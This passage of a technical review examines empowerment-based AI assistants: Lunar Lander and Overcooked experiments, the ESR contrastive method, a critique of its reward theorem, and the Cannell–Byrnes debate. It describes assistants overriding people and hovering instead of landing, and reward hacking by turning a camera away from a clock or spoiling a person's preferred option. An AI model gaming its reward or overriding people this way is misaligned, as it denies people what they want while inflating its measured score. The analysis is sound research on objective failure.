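| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Slow to change action | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Often takes a wrong action | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Never fires main engine | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The empowerment term helped most with the error-prone player, whom the ordinary assistant made slightly worse. It made almost no difference to the slow player. These landing rates somewhat overstate how well both assistants perform, because Du and colleagues trained several of each kind and reported the one that worked best with each player.

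Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then took part. Each played 25 practice games, followed by 50 games with each assistant. They were not told how the assistants differed, and the order varied between participants. Both assistants had already trained for 500 games with the slow simulated player and continued to learn during play. People landed successfully in 17% of games without the empowerment term and 33% with it, with standard deviations of 9 and 7 percentage points. Such a large difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001).

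This is good evidence that the term improved the assistant in this game. Du and colleagues reported no landing rate for unaided participants, so the results don't show how much either assistant improved on playing alone. It is also unclear how much the assistants learned from each person. One reviewer doubted that 50 games with a person would change an assistant much after 500 with a simulated player, and the study did not compare the assistants with one that had stopped learning.

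With the empowerment term, the assistant helped by slowing the craft and keeping it level, and most participants learned to use the extra time to steer. The proxy rewards this because a craft that is tumbling or falling fast will end up in much the same place whichever thrusters fire, while a slow, upright one can still go in many directions. Without the term, the assistant sometimes let the craft build up too much speed or swung it away from where the person was trying to go.

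Participants also rated seven statements about each assistant from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). If the seven comparisons are independent, there is about a 30% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. Du and colleagues therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. After the correction, the only significant difference was that people agreed more strongly that the assistant with the empowerment term made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55, corrected p = 0.007).

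The result for perceived control was weaker, although preserving control was the main reason for using empowerment. The average rating for having sufficient control was 4.7 with the empowerment term and 3.6 without it, but the corrected p-value was 0.175. With only 20 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Participants also slightly agreed, with an average rating of 4.5, that the empowerment assistant often overrode useful controls. When asked which assistant they preferred and did better with, they most often gave the strongest possible preference for the one with the term, though the average was a milder 4.9.

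People may also have influence that they find hard to use. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, give the example of a keyboard with its letters shuffled. Each key still produces exactly one letter, so the typist can affect the text just as much as before, but typing becomes much harder. They propose scoring an interface by the mutual information between a person's command x_t and the whole change of state that follows:

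$$I(x_t;(s_t,s_{t+1})) = I(s_t;x_t) + I(x_t;s_{t+1}\mid s_t)$$

The term I(x_t; s_{t+1} | s_t) measures how much the command influences the next state. The term I(s_t; x_t) is high when people use a wide range of commands overall but a predictable one in each situation, which Reddy and colleagues take as a sign that the interface is intuitive. In 540,000 recorded examples of people using keyboards and eye-tracking controls, higher scores tended to go with better performance (average rank correlation 0.43). They then had 12 people use a mouse with distorted movements while a program adjusted the mapping to raise the score. In under 30 minutes, the program found a mapping that let people reach targets faster than a random one did. A random mapping is easy to beat, but the program used no ratings or information about the targets.

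### When the assistant won't land

The weight on the empowerment term, c_emp, needed careful tuning. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated players and got the best results at 0.001. When the weight was too high, the assistant tended to override the person and hover.

The reward favors hovering because a craft in open air can still reach many places, while one that has landed can go nowhere. The assistant also collects the bonus at every step but gets the landing reward only once, since landing ends the game. Suppose it can either land now for a reward of L or hover indefinitely for a bonus of b per step. With discount factor γ, hovering is worth b/(1 − γ), or 100b when γ = 0.99. The assistant will then prefer to hover if b is more than 1% of L.

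Lunar Lander ends at touchdown, so landing uses up the person's options. The person wants to land, but the assistant has a reason to preserve those options, much like the agent that took the sushi off the conveyor belt before anyone could eat it. A longer horizon might help if the game continued after touchdown and fuel were limited, because landing safely would then protect later options.

Tuning solved the problem in this game, but it relied on information the method was supposed to do without. Du and colleagues knew the players were trying to land, so they could count how often they succeeded and tell that 0.001 was a good weight. A designer who didn't know what people wanted couldn't tune the weight this way.

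Assistants can be too cautious even if their objective has no empowerment term. Participants in the 2018 study by Reddy and colleagues complained that the assistant, whose reward penalised speed and tilt, stabilised the craft too aggressively and slowed its descent. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) saw a more extreme case in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, where eight people played a modified Lunar Lander. An assistant trained to imitate an expert adjusted every action. It raised successful landings from 14% to 68.2%, but in 13.8% of games it kept the craft from landing until time ran out, which never happened when people played alone.

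McMahan and colleagues reduced the problem by having the assistant step in less often. Their version replaces the person's action only if its own has a higher expected value for every possible goal. It will stop the craft from flipping over, which is bad wherever the person wants to land, but it won't choose between landing sites. People landed 91.7% of the time with this version, ran out of time in only 0.1% of games, and rated it easier and more controllable than constant assistance. They crashed more often, though, in 8.2% of games compared with 3.6%. Unlike empowerment, the method also needs an expert program that learned the task while able to see the goal, and a set of possible goals to check, although approximate goals worked in a simulated robot-arm task.

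McMahan and colleagues write that empowerment-based assistance typically performs worse than goal inference because it does not directly help a person reach a goal. They did not test an empowerment assistant themselves, so the direct evidence still comes from the grid results. Du and colleagues similarly conclude from those results that general empowerment is not the best method when an assistant can infer a person's goals accurately. The 2018 simulations by Reddy and colleagues also favour inference when the assistant knows the possible landing sites and has a roughly correct model of the player. The assistant then did better by explicitly estimating the site than by learning from the raw controls.

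Du and colleagues propose combining the two methods. In the grid, an assistant could infer the goal while the person was making progress and switch to empowerment if they got stuck. It would then have a reason to move the block even if it still didn't know where the person wanted to go.

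## How does the 2024 contrastive method estimate and raise empowerment?

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) introduced Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), which estimates empowerment using neural networks trained on recordings of the person and the assistant acting together. A successor representation describes a situation by the states that tend to follow it. ESR's estimate replaced the variance proxy that Du and colleagues used, which needed a simulator to try out random actions and counted spread caused by chance as if the person had caused it.

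### A future drawn at random

ESR tries to raise effective empowerment, the discounted sum of the information that the person's actions carry about later states. The information at each step can be written as

$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+\mid s)}\right].$$

The later state s⁺ is the state K steps ahead, where K is drawn at random from a geometric distribution. This is like tossing a weighted coin after every step and stopping with probability 1 − γ, so the chance of stopping at step k is (1 − γ)γ^(k−1). At γ = 0.9, the chance is 10% for the next step and about 4% for the tenth, and 12% of draws land more than twenty steps ahead. A program can draw K and take the state K steps later in a recording, so it doesn't need to predict future states.

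The fraction inside the logarithm divides the probability of s⁺ given the situation and the person's action by its probability given the situation alone. Suppose a person at a junction is equally likely to step left, toward the garden, or right, toward the kitchen. If the assistant clears a block from the garden path, the person has a 90% chance of being in the place they stepped toward at the sampled moment and a 10% chance of being in the other. If the step is unknown, the probability of each place is 50%. When the person steps left and ends up in the garden, the ratio is therefore 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If the assistant leaves the block where it is, the person ends up in the kitchen whichever way they step. Both probabilities are then 1, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero.

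Mutual information is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often each action and outcome occur together. Myers and colleagues also describe it geometrically, as the distance between the average forecast and the single-action forecast furthest from it, but this is true only for some patterns of behaviour. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, uses the average distance instead. For the person who goes to the kitchen nine times in ten and otherwise picks evenly among three other rooms, the average distance is 0.63 bits and the largest is 4.9 bits. ESR's training procedure estimates the average, so the mistake in the description doesn't affect the method.

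Effective empowerment is also more practical to maximise, because Ji and colleagues knew of no method that maximises empowerment in its original sense in large worlds with continuous states.

### Learning to recognise the future that followed

Estimating the two probabilities directly is hard when a state is a whole game screen, because there are too many possible screens and most never recur. Contrastive learning avoids this problem by training a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. A matching pair is a situation and a state that later followed it, while a mismatched pair combines the same situation with a later state from elsewhere in the recordings.

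The version that ESR uses comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. The network receives a context c and N candidate futures, one of which really followed, and has to pick it out. The best possible guesser would give candidate i the probability

$$\frac{p(x_i\mid c)/p(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(x_j\mid c)/p(x_j)}.$$

The ratio divides by p(x) because a state that is common across all the recordings often turns up as a decoy, so seeing it is only weak evidence that it is the true one. Suppose that, over all the recordings, the person is in the garden 5% of the time and in the kitchen 20% of the time. After a step to the left with the path clear, the garden has a ratio of 0.9/0.05 = 18 and the kitchen has 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If the person could not have reached the other two candidates, the guesser picks the garden with a probability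 of 18/18.5, or 97%. A network that learns to guess well must learn these ratios, even though it isn't given any probabilities.

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had already used this approach to train agents to reach their own goals. The context was a state and the agent's action, and the true future was drawn a geometrically distributed number of steps ahead. The learned score measured how much each action raised the chance of later being in a given state, so an agent could choose the action with the highest score for its goal. Myers and colleagues used the same kind of score to measure how much difference another agent's action makes.

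In both methods, one network turns the context into a list of numbers, a second network turns the future state into another list of the same length, and the score is the inner product of the two: multiply the matching entries and add the results. ESR normally uses lists of 100 numbers. Training takes a batch of N true pairs, with contexts x₁ to x_N and futures y₁ to y_N, and lets each pair's future serve as a decoy for the others. The networks learn to maximise

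$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_i^\top y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j^\top y_i}}\right].$$

The first term trains the network to identify which future goes with a given context, and the second trains it to identify which context goes with a given future. ESR needs both because a network trained on the first term alone could add any amount to all the scores for one context without changing its predictions, and those additions would distort comparisons between actions. With both terms, the best scores equal the logarithm of the ratio plus a constant that is the same for every context and future.

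### From three representations to a reward

ESR learns three of these lists, or representations:

- φ(s, a^R, a^H) represents the situation, the assistant's action and the person's action.
- φ′(s, a^R) represents the situation and the assistant's action, without the person's.
- ψ(s⁺) represents a future state.

It trains φ and φ′ to match ψ, with one copy of the loss for each. Once training has converged, the two scores for a future state g are

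$$\phi^\top\psi(g) = \log\frac{P(g\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{C_1\,P(g)}, \qquad \phi'^\top\psi(g) = \log\frac{P(g\mid s,a^R)}{C_2\,P(g)},$$

where C₁ and C₂ are the constants. Subtracting one from the other removes P(g), the overall frequency of the future state:

$$(\phi-\phi')^\top\psi(g) = \log\frac{P(g\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{P(g\mid s,a^R)} + \log\frac{C_2}{C_1}.$$

Apart from the constant, this is the logarithm inside the mutual information. In the garden example, with natural logarithms and no constants, the first score is log 18 = 2.89 and the second is log(0.5/0.05) = 2.30. The difference is 0.59, which is log 1.8, or 0.85 bits. If the person steps left but ends up in the kitchen, the scores are −0.69 and 0.92, a difference of −1.61, or −2.32 bits. The first outcome happens 90% of the time and the second 10%, so the average is 0.53 bits, which is the empowerment of a person whose two-way choice works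 nine times in ten.

ESR gives the assistant this difference as its reward at each step:

$$r = \big(\phi(s,a^R,a^H)-\phi'(s,a^R)\big)^\top\psi(g),$$

with g drawn from what followed. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then do the rest, because maximising a discounted sum of rewards is what such algorithms are for. Myers and colleagues used a standard one called soft actor-critic. Training repeats a cycle: the person and the assistant act together for an episode, the program stores the recording, the contrastive losses update the three representations, and the new rewards update the assistant's policy. At no point does the assistant estimate what the person wants. Myers and colleagues also proved a theorem that links this objective to the reward a person obtains, under strong assumptions about what people want.

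The discounted sum gives the assistant a reason to take steps that raise empowerment only later. If clearing the garden path takes three preliminary moves that add no empowerment, the 0.53 bits at the end still count for 0.53 × 0.9³, or 0.39 bits, at the start. An assistant that considered only the current step would have no reason to make the first move. In a grid world, Myers and colleagues found that such a greedy version did far worse than the version with γ = 0.9.

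They argue that the constants don't matter, since they add the same amount to the reward at every step. This is true if all episodes are equally long. But if the assistant could end an episode early, as the lander did by touching down, a constant bonus would give it a reason to keep going, and a constant penalty a reason to stop.

The random draw of g also makes the reward noisy. Myers and colleagues derived a formula that averages over the draw, assuming that the representations of future states follow a normal distribution, but it worked less well in practice. Each score also reflects what the situation itself reveals about the future, which can be far more than the person's action adds. With six available actions, one action can carry at most log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits. The reward may therefore be a small difference between two large estimates, which makes it sensitive to errors in either. The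 loss is also least accurate for large values. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the loss's estimate of mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 8 bits for a batch of 256. ESR calculates ratios from the representations, so this ceiling does not apply to it directly. But once the true future is easy to pick out from a small batch, the loss does little to make a large ratio more accurate.

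The original definition does not require the assistant's own action, a^R, in either representation. Including it helped, especially in grids with many blocks, and Myers and colleagues think this is because it makes true futures easier to recognise. Including a^R also changes what the reward measures. Suppose the person and the assistant share a light switch, and each flips it at random half the time. The person's flip alone gives no information about whether the light will be on, so the person has no effective control over it. Someone who also knows what the assistant did can work out what difference the person made, so the reward that includes a^R is one bit. An assistant could therefore act erratically enough to ruin the person's control of the light without losing any reward at that step.

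### Crowded grids and shared kitchens

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR in the grid world of Du and colleagues, with 2, 5, 7 or 10 blocks, training each method 20 times from different random starting points. With two blocks, ESR and the 2020 method earned similar rewards in the end, although ESR learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR did significantly better, and the 2020 method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The goal-inference method from the 2020 study and another method that inferred the person's reward also failed in all but the two-block version.

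ESR measures influence over the futures that the person's own behaviour leads to, while the 2020 method considers random behaviour. ESR also learns its estimate instead of calculating the spread of simulated runs. The comparison does not show which of these changes explains the difference in results. Although the two inference methods failed, goal inference can work, as Laidlaw and colleagues showed in Minecraft a year later.

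The second set of tests used a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built this version to study cooperation in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it for 20 points. Each cook can move in four directions, wait or interact with whatever is in front of them. According to *BCR-DRL* (2024), which used the same layouts, each one tests a different part of cooperation. The cooks must avoid collisions in the Cramped Room and plan their paths around a central obstacle in the Coordination Ring. In Asymmetric Advantages they work in separate areas, each with easier access to different things.

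The person in these tests was a program from Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*. They made it by behaviour cloning, which means training a network to predict what human players did in each situation and then letting it play by its own predictions. The average scores were:

| Kitchen | Random assistant | 2020 method | Reward inference | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 69.26 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 91.33 ± 4.08 |
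| Asymmetric Advantages | 59.36 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 72.00 ± 5.37 |
| Coordination Ring | 6.02 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 8.40 ± 0.69 |

ESR had the highest average in all three kitchens. The random assistant is the more informative comparison, because the 2020 method did worse than random in every kitchen and reward inference did not clearly beat it in any. In the Cramped Room, ESR led to about one more soup per game than the random assistant, 4.6 against 3.5. In the Coordination Ring, ESR's average of 8.40 points is worth less than half a soup, so most games must have ended without one.

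A random assistant scores well in the Cramped Room, presumably because the simulated cook can make soup alone if nobody blocks its way for long. The 2020 method scored 5.13, about one soup in four games, which suggests that its assistant spent much of its time blocking the cook. The table includes no assistant trained on the game's points, so it doesn't show how much better than ESR an assistant could do.

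In one recorded game in the Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for the simulated cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot. Another pot was nearly full, and an assistant rewarded only for points might well have finished that one first. Myers and colleagues interpret the choice as following the person's lead, because the assistant's onion increases the effect of the person's own. This is only one example, but it is consistent with what the reward measures.

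All the people in these experiments were simulated, so the evidence for ESR is weaker in one respect than the 2020 evidence, which included 20 human players. Human play shaped the simulated Overcooked partner, but that partner does not get annoyed, change its strategy when the assistant helps, or stop trying when it doesn't. Effective empowerment depends on how the person behaves, so a person who adapts would change the quantity the assistant is learning to raise.

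### What the assistant needs to observe

ESR needs the person's action to compute φ. In a game, the program records every button press. Outside games, as Myers and colleagues acknowledge, actions may be hard to observe, and an assistant would have to infer them from something like video. Inference errors change the reward. If a person's choice between two options always works but the assistant misreads it one time in ten, the information between the recorded action and the outcome is 0.53 bits instead of 1. The assistant could then increase its reward by making the person's actions easier to recognize, without giving the person any more control.

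The assistant must also learn by trial and error with the person it helps. The estimates describe what happens under the current behaviour of both, so recordings from earlier in training go out of date as the assistant changes. In the grid worlds, training took about 250,000 steps with two blocks and about 1.5 million with ten. At one step per second, that is nearly three days nonstop for the easiest grid and more than 17 for the hardest, with an assistant that starts out acting at random. Du and colleagues had shortened training with human players by training first with a simulated one. Myers and colleagues hope to shorten it with methods that can learn from recordings of other policies. Yang and colleagues, who also train assistants on effective empowerment, calculate it from sampled simulator runs instead of contrastive estimates. This is practical in a small grid, but it requires a simulator,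 which the contrastive method does not.

Finally, ESR assumes that the person and the assistant perceive the same state. If the assistant perceives more than the person does, ESR may reward it for influence that the person never notices. Klyubin and colleagues had excluded such influence by measuring empowerment through the agent's own sensors. Myers and colleagues also warn that if the assistant can limit what it observes, this could lead to reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured reward without doing what its designers intended.

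An assistant could raise the reward without giving the person more control by looking away from whatever makes the person predictable. Suppose someone always goes to the garden in the morning and the kitchen in the afternoon. An assistant that can see a clock knows the person's action in advance, so the action adds nothing to its forecast and the reward is zero. If the assistant turns its camera away from the clock, and its observations are split equally between morning and afternoon, each step toward the garden or the kitchen looks like a free choice that determines where the person ends up, and the reward rises to one bit. The assistant could not do this in the grid and kitchen experiments, because its observations were fixed, but a robot that can move its camera or a program that decides which records to read could.

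## Does more empowerment mean people get more of what they want?

An assistant that raises a person's effective empowerment gives their actions more influence over what happens next. People mostly value influence for what they can do with it, so we need a reason to expect that more influence will get them more of what they want. Myers and colleagues offered one, a theorem that was, to their knowledge, the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward.

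### A guaranteed minimum

The theorem concerns a person who is only roughly rational. Let Q be the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking a given action. The person chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^{βQ}, where β measures how consistently they pick the better one. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best action. Let J be the total reward the person gets, averaged over everything they might want and every starting position. Then, for any β above zero and any discount factor close enough to 1,

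$$\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H,\pi_R)^{1/2} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}^{\gamma}_{\pi_R}(\pi_H), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathcal{J} \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}.$$

Average reward is at least a certain multiple of the square root of effective empowerment. Here e is about 2.718, and empowerment is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

The theorem assumes that the person's possible wishes are spread evenly, so Myers and colleagues divide a fixed amount of reward among the states, with every division equally likely. They then shift the rewards to average zero and multiply them by 1 − γ, so that the total doesn't grow with the horizon. (Their printed formula scales before it shifts, which would make the average negative, but they describe the average as zero.) Because the average is zero, J measures how much better the person does than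 someone who acts without regard to the person's wishes. The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable and that the horizon is very long.

The proof relies on the fact that if every state remains reachable, the effects of any single action eventually fade. Where the person is likely to be in the distant future then depends on how they habitually behave, which depends on what they want. An action can therefore reveal something about that future only by revealing something about the person's reward function, so it carries at most as much information about the future as about the reward function.

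The next step limits how much an action can reveal about the reward function. If k actions have Q-values between 0 and 1, the entropy of the person's choice is at least log k − (β/e)². Learning the reward function therefore removes at most (β/e)² nats of uncertainty about what they will do. The limit is lower when the Q-values are closer together, which lets Myers and colleagues replace (β/e)² with (βJ/e)². Together, the two steps give the inequality in the limit as γ approaches 1.

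The proof's step from the limit to discount factors below 1 is invalid. In many worlds, both sides of the inequality shrink to zero as the horizon grows, and the limit doesn't show which side is larger at finite horizons. Suppose a person chooses at each step which of two rooms to be in next, with γ = 0.99 and β = 1. Because of the scaling, one more visit to the better room is worth less than 0.01, so the person picks that room at most 50.25% of the time. Their average reward is about 0.0008, compared with about 0.25 for perfect choices. But each choice determines where they go next, so their effective empowerment is about 0.005 nats. The square root of that is about 0.07, which exceeds the theorem's upper bound of 0.0003.

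A longer horizon makes the mismatch worse, because J shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ, while the square root of empowerment shrinks only in proportion to √(1 − γ). For a more rational person, the inequality holds at some horizons but fails at longer ones. The inequality can fail because effective empowerment counts a person's influence even when they don't direct it at anything they want, so someone who presses buttons at random can affect a great deal without gaining anything. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* adapts the theorem to a model's own actions under the same assumptions, so it provides no independent support.

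Even a correct version of the bound would not guarantee that raising empowerment raises reward. Suppose β is 10 and an assistant raises effective empowerment from 0.01 to 0.04 nats. The guaranteed minimum reward would double, from 0.027 to 0.054, but the actual reward could fall from 0.2 to 0.1 without violating the bound.

The assumption about wishes also describes people poorly, because it makes a state in which someone's house has burned down as likely to be their favourite as one in which it is still standing. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions would need a correction favouring the states that people are more likely to want. An assistant would then need some of the information about goals that the method was meant to avoid needing. Assuming that people can always get back to every state also excludes the irreversible decisions where keeping options open matters most.

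Ji and colleagues prove a related result for empowerment in its original sense. In worlds with a finite number of states, a state's empowerment gives a lower bound on how well an agent there can adapt to a reward function it learns about later, provided that the possible rewards favour no particular direction. They also show that when some rewards are more likely than others, a highly empowered state may allow no useful adaptation. For example, a library with 64 novels gives 6 bits of empowerment and a pharmacy counter with two medicines gives 1 bit, but a sick person will usually be better off at the counter. In continuous worlds, they show that empowerment can grow without limit while the possible gain becomes arbitrarily small. A thermostat with a million distinguishable settings gives about 20 bits, even if the settings all lie within a hundredth of a degree.

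*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that anyone who can attain many different goals must have high empowerment. For instance, if a person can reach any of four separate goals 90% of the time, their empowerment is at least 1.37 bits. But a person can have high empowerment without being able to attain any of the things they want. Full control over which of four goals is reached amounts to only 2 bits, while ten switches that produce 1,024 patterns of coloured lights provide 10 bits, so an assistant that maximises empowerment would give the person the switches instead.

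Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared measures of influence and attainment in simulated random worlds built to exclude the failures they had identified. The measures were correlated, but they ranked the same state as best only about half the time.

### People who have made up their minds

Effective empowerment has a further problem with people who know what they want. It is an average over the actions a person actually takes:

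$$I(a^H;s^+\mid s) = \sum_a \pi_H(a\mid s)\,D_{KL}\big(\rho(s^+\mid s,a)\,\|\,\rho(s^+\mid s)\big).$$

Here ρ is the forecast of the later state, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the forecast for one action is from the average forecast. Myers and colleagues' geometric description (Remark 3.1) uses the largest divergence instead of the average divergence. The two are equal only when the person chooses actions in the proportions that achieve the channel capacity, because every action in use is then equally far from the average forecast and no unused action is farther away.

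Suppose someone picks among three options with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and each option always leads to a different result. Their effective empowerment is 0.16 bits. If they had no preference and picked each option with equal probability, it would be 1.58 bits.

No assistant can fix this by making the person's actions more effective. Mutual information can also be written as

$$I(a^H;s^+\mid s) = H(a^H\mid s) - H(a^H\mid s,s^+) \le H(a^H\mid s),$$

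so it can never exceed the entropy of the person's choices. The decided person already has all the effective empowerment their behaviour allows. To raise it further, the assistant has to make them less predictable.

Some ways of doing so are helpful. Suppose the person is roughly rational with β = 1 and values the three options at 4.6, 0 and 0, which gives about the probabilities above. An assistant could improve the other two until all three are worth 4.6. The person would then choose evenly, and their average reward would rise slightly, from 4.5 to 4.6. But the assistant could also spoil the favourite, which is often easier than improving two options. All three would then be worth nothing, and the person would again choose evenly. Effective empowerment would be 1.58 bits in both cases, so the training signal would be the same.

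The assistant can gain this way only if it can affect how the person chooses. It might do so by changing the options or what the person knows about them. Even if the person's response to each situation is fixed, as it was for the simulated cook in the 2024 experiments, the assistant can steer them towards situations in which they hesitate.

The incentive also depends on whose choices the estimate covers. If three equally common groups of people each have a different firm favourite, an estimate that pools the groups gives 1.58 bits, even though no individual is undecided. Once the record of someone's past choices shows which group they belong to, the estimate for that person falls to nearly zero. The theorem's version of effective empowerment includes this record, so the score falls as the person's tastes become known.

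Channel capacity removes the incentive to make people waver. It is calculated using the distribution of actions that gives the highest value, so the three options offer 1.58 bits whatever the person prefers. But Heitzig and Potham point out that the behaviour it assumes is of no real use to the person. The policy that achieves capacity is usually close to random, whereas someone pursuing a goal acts fairly predictably. They also argue that channel capacity suits a fully rational person, because it doesn't account for the mistakes real people make.

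A hallway with four doors shows what this leaves out. The person wants the kitchen and follows the signs on the doors. An assistant could take the signs down, so the person picks a door at random, or swap them, so every sign leads to the wrong room. The table gives the results for a single visit, before the person can learn from mistakes. The fourth column shows goal revelation, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define as the mutual information between a person's goal and the path the person then takes. The values in that column assume each room is equally likely to be the goal.

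| Signs | Effective empowerment | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Missing | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 25% |
| Swapped | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0% |

Effective empowerment is highest when the person has no idea where they are going. Empowerment is the same in all three cases, so it gives an assistant no reason to remove the signs or put them back. Goal revelation falls to zero when the signs are missing, because a random choice shows nothing about what the person wants. But swapping the signs doesn't lower it, because anyone who knows how they were swapped can still work out the goal from the room the person enters.

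Only the chance of success puts the three cases in the right order. Heitzig and Potham build their measure from such chances. For every candidate goal g, they estimate the probability C(g) that the person would attain it if they tried, with a discount for delay. They then combine the results into

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C(g)^\zeta,$$

where an exponent ζ above 1 favours reliable success. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, the hallway scores 2 with correct signs and −2 with none. The score doesn't depend on which goal the person has, so a decided person and an undecided one score the same. But an assistant needs a list of candidate goals and a model of how people pursue them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't recommend any of these measures as a safe objective on its own, and they warn that a system rewarded for attainment can exploit the choice of goals on the list.

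### Choosing to have fewer options

People also sometimes give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues name this as perhaps the main risk of their approach, and give the example of a couple deciding to have a child. Parents have far fewer places they can go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. The effect on the parents' empowerment depends on what the state includes. If it records only where the family travels, having a child reduces their empowerment. If it also records what the child learns and does, the parents gain a new kind of influence.

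The conflict is clearer when a choice opens up no new options. Suppose a person can enter any of three careers, can't change afterwards, and can put off the decision indefinitely. Each step before the decision has four possible outcomes, including waiting, so empowerment is 2 bits. After the decision there is only one outcome, so empowerment is zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever gives a total of 20 bits and committing at once gives 2. The assistant therefore has a reason to keep the person from deciding, which is also why Du and colleagues' assistant hovered instead of landing.

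Some people would even pay to lose an option they have no intention of using. Kreps's account of flexibility excluded them, but Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, described them formally. Their person judges each item x in two ways: u(x) is how good it seems when they choose the menu in advance, and w(x) is how tempting it is when they come to eat. A menu M is worth

$$V(M) = \max_{x\in M}\big[u(x)+w(x)\big] - \max_{y\in M} w(y).$$

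Suppose fruit has u = 4 and w = 0, while cake has u = 1 and w = 2. A menu with only fruit is worth 4. With both on the menu, the person still eats the fruit, since its u + w is 4 and the cake's is 3, but the menu is worth only 2 because resisting the cake takes self-control, which subtracts 2. If the cake's temptation, w, rises to 5, they eat it, and the menu is worth 1. In both cases the person is better off without the cake, but removing it reduces their empowerment from 1 bit to zero.

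A longer horizon resolves some of these conflicts. Locking away an addictive drug reduces a person's options tonight but may preserve many more over the following years. Studying for an exam and repaying a debt follow the same pattern. But a longer horizon doesn't help when someone would have eaten the fruit anyway, because removing the cake makes the meal easier without adding any later options. Nor does it help with a promise to a friend, who values the promise because it rules something out.

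### Is empowering people almost enough?

The problems so far would matter less if people's long-term aims all required roughly the same things. Cannell (2022) argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that they do. He claims that a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks, doesn't need a detailed model of human values and can simply empower people. He reasons that people are more likely to get whatever they want in the distant future if they are alive, healthy, wealthy and well informed.

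Cannell also argues that a model of someone's values will contain errors and that the values themselves will change, so a plan based on the model becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends. He thinks power remains useful whatever people come to want. He also expects any capable AGI to estimate its own empowerment and to model people's minds, so an altruistic AGI would differ from a selfish one mainly in whose empowerment it tried to raise. He cites the experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues as early evidence.

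In the discussion that followed the essay, Cannell wrote that as the discount factor approaches 1, planning for a person's power becomes equivalent to planning for their values, for a wide class of values. The choice of careers is a counterexample. Someone who cares only about being a doctor should commit to medicine immediately, and the more patient they are, the more they gain from doing so. But the plan that maximises their power is never to commit, whatever the discount factor. The theorems by Turner and colleagues don't rule this out, because they concern an agent that later uses the options it keeps open.

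Steven Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, raised the same objection more generally. People want power so that they can eventually exchange it for things such as friendship, beauty and fun. An AGI that values only their power would have a reason to prevent that exchange, and it might change what people care about so that they no longer want to make it. In his example, automatically enforced contracts might coordinate people better than trust does. An AGI could introduce the contracts and remove people's capacity for trust and friendship, leaving them more powerful but without something they had valued for its own sake.

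One of Cannell's replies, which Byrnes printed alongside his criticisms, is that an AGI could maximise people's power as of a particular date, such as 2048, and be indifferent to how they spent it afterwards. Byrnes agreed that this version would avoid his objection. But an AGI that maximised the would-be doctor's options at the end of ten years would keep them out of medicine for a decade. For needs that arise before the date, Cannell would have the AGI learn people's short-term preferences and how heavily they discount the future, which is why his title includes the word "almost". The AGI would therefore still have to infer people's goals for the period in which most everyday assistance takes place, although he expects short-term preferences to be much easier to learn than long-term ones.

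Choosing the date is difficult too. A commenter on Cannell's essay observed that an early cut-off makes the AGI short-sighted, while a late one keeps people from ever spending their money. The commenter also argued that people sometimes need to make commitments that reduce their power, giving the examples of tourists on a deep-sea submarine and protesters who let others tie them to a tree. Cannell replied that such people are often trading one kind of power for another. The tourist, for example, comes back with knowledge and a good story. He accepted that someone who eats an expensive meal alone does sacrifice long-term power for pleasure.

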